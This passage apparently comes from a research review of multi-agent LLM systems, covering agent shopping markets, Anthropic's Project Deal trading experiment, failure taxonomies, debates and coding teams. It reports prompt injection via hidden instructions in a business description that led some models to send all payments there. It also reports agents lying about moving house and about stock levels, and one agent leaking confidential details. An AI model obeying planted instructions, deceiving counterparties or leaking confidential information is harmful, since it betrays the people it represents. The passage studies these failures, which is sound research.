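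Model strength mattered more consistently when businesses tried to manipulate the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt, including fake awards and instructions hidden in a restaurant's description. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used hidden instructions. Model strength predicted performance less reliably on ordinary purchases. In the restaurant market, for example, the open model GPT-OSS-20B did better than GPT-4o.

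The experimenters controlled the goods, prices and customers' needs, so this market is more like a laboratory experiment than a real shopping site. The agents did not learn from earlier purchases, and businesses could not build a reputation. The main score counts only customers' gains, so a lower price raises it without increasing the combined surplus of customers and businesses.

### Trading for colleagues

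In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

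In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals each with Opus than with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more (about 13 percent of the average price) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (about 12 percent). One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Some simpler comparisons exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. In the same-item estimate, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of this, and the rest is probably due to differences in the goods. Even that estimate could be too high if Opus was better at choosing which deals to pursue.

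People showed little sign of noticing the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, though deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average 4. Before learning which model had represented them, people also ranked their results from the four markets in the survey. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 percent, which means many people may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

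The price results agree with the laboratory finding that an owner's gain depends on which model bargains for them. Instructions mattered less. People who told their agents to negotiate aggressively sold goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and Anthropic found no clear benefit after accounting for this. However, dominant agents did earn more per deal in the negotiation contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Anthropic could easily have missed such an effect because its market was small and involved only coworkers.

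Project Deal also shows how information can get lost between a person and an agent. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent could not check with him later. Another agent told a trading partner that it had been busy moving house, apparently because it was imitating a person.

The participants were volunteers who worked together and had little reason to cheat one another, and every agent was a version of Claude. The results include prices and numbers of deals, but not how much of the possible surplus the agents captured. A market among strangers might produce harder bargaining and larger differences between models.

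### Counting failures in transcripts

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven existing systems in which agents work together on tasks such as programming. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play employees at a software company. Six experts examined transcripts to help develop a list of 14 types of failure. The full dataset has 1,642 transcripts, each marked for whether each type of failure occurred.

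They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Human coders reached 0.88, and a model judge reached 0.77 against the experts. The judge's marks matched the experts' 94 percent of the time, but the formula implies that about 74 percent would have matched by chance, because most marks are "no".

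Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 percent of all recorded failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.9 percent, and withholding information 0.85 percent. Together they account for less than a tenth, which seems to contradict HiddenBench, where undisclosed facts caused most of the failures.

Two differences between these systems and a hidden profile could explain this. Agents that write a program together usually start with the same request, so they have less private information to withhold. Annotators may also overlook what an agent failed to say. Such omissions are easier to spot in a hidden profile, where the experimenter knows which facts should have come up, and in Sanzaru, where Li and colleagues showed the annotators every agent's private view.

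A judge with good overall agreement can still miss cases where agents withhold information. If agents withheld information in one transcript out of 100, a judge that never reported this failure would still be right about it 99 percent of the time.

An experiment on training shows that judged and counted withholding can diverge. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents each see part of a table of ratings and have to choose the best option together. The training rewards messages that reduce

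−Σ log₂ *P*(correct option | what agent *i* knows),

where the sum covers all the agents and an ideal reasoner calculates the probabilities. If a message raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. Repeating a fact that everyone knows is worth nothing.

Three small models trained in this way improved on seven other collaboration tests, including HiddenBench and Silo-Bench, and disclosed more of their private facts. But a judge found withholding at almost the same rate before training (18.5 percent) as after (18.7 percent). A low rate of withholding found by a judge is therefore weak evidence that agents are telling each other what matters.

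The mix of failures also depends on how much agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the 14 types to newer agents that can consult a stronger model. Ignored input and incorrect checking were the most common failures. On software repairs, agents ignored advice especially often when they had not chosen when to seek it. A system with little communication can look better on this measure because its agents receive less advice to ignore.

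### Colleagues on separate machines

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files, tools and principal, and could reach the others only by message. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6, in commercial software such as Claude Code and Codex. Their tasks ranged from legal work to sales.

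In the legal tasks, a lead agent prepared a document while its colleagues held some of the source material. The experimenters varied whether the assignment said who had it. Leads usually contacted colleagues when told what they held, but otherwise often ignored the directory of colleagues. One lead reported that a commitment letter was unavailable, although a colleague in the directory had it.

This fits the contrast between AsymPuzl and HiddenBench. The newer result also shows that an agent may fail to ask even when it knows a document is missing. But withholding information is sometimes sensible. Another lead, for example, said it had no reason to send privileged legal work to colleagues who had not requested it.

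Much of this was not visible in the scores for the finished documents. The lead without the commitment letter still scored 0.74 out of 1. Another lead scored 0.91 on a zoning report without contacting the only other agent, which had the text of the zoning rules. A long, competent document can evidently earn most of the marks without the missing information. Replacing the lead changed the scores, but replacing the specialists made little systematic difference.

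Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. Often the agent couldn't, because the documents were on the colleague's machine. But in one run where both agents could use the web, the lead agent accepted a colleague's quotations from news sites as confirmation without opening any of the sites. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds a similar lack of checking in other systems. Criticism and verification appeared in up to half of responses where agents debated, but in less than 5 percent elsewhere.

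Noticing a problem did not always help. A shopping agent wanted eight tents, but the seller's agent said only two were left, when the warehouse had 40. The shopping agent pointed out that public shipping records contradicted the claim, but eventually gave up. The seller's agent may have been following its instructions.

In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42 percent) missed gains that the two sides could have shared. In earlier experiments with private payoff tables, agents also made little use of their different priorities. In a dispute over a service failure, both agents recorded the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential details about the failure's cause, a leak that checking the contract alone would have missed.

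The researchers wrote these scenarios to expose failures, so the runs can't show how often the same problems occur in ordinary business. Each model also ran mainly in software designed for it, which makes it hard to separate the model's effects from the software's. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims about which failures occur, but not about which model has the most.

### Debates that end with the wrong answer

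Many teams hold no private facts. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates in which agents discussed questions from fields such as medicine, finance and programming. They found that agents failed to correct an error in 94.9 percent of the debates and had trouble reaching agreement in 83.4 percent. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error.

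The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreement too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong interpretation that persists | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but agents in the failed debates were much more likely to settle on an answer too soon. This agrees with Mansuri and colleagues' finding that teams gain less from discussion when members hide their disagreements. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On two sets of questions that require combining several documents, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent.

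The labels agreed fairly well with human judgments on 200 failed debates, but the researchers developed them from failures. The agents also ran on open models, some small and old, so stronger models may give in less often.

### Programs whose parts do not fit together

Programming is a firmer test because software can check whether the agents' work fits together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares failed runs by Claude Opus 4.8 working alone and in parallel with other agents. When one agent did the whole job, 92 percent of failures involved code that did not do what the tests required. When agents worked in parallel, a common failure was that each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the two halves passed the joint tests. These cases made up 58 percent of the failures the researchers classed as contradictory.

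The agents sent messages early but read them late, so an agent might not see a warning until after it had written the conflicting code. *CooperBench* (2026) also attributes failures to broken promises and to wrong expectations about what a partner is doing, even when agents have shared their plans. In the shared codebases, however, agents often tried to keep their promises and still failed. Sharing a plan did not ensure that two changing pieces of code stayed compatible, just as agreeing on a meeting time in CalBench did not ensure that everyone entered the same slot.

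Two other studies of coding teams seem to disagree about how much such agreements matter. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) finds a missing agreement between agents in only five of about 800 failures, while agents that stopped too early account for 128. But *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), which examines 1,440 failed checks of finished programs, identifies agreements between agents as one of the main bottlenecks.

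The difference probably comes partly from what the studies count. If one agent builds a login page that doesn't work, and three features built by other agents depend on it, counting causes gives one failure, but counting failed checks may give four. In the second study, 11 percent of failed checks were cascades like this, in which one agent's error made other agents' correct work fail.
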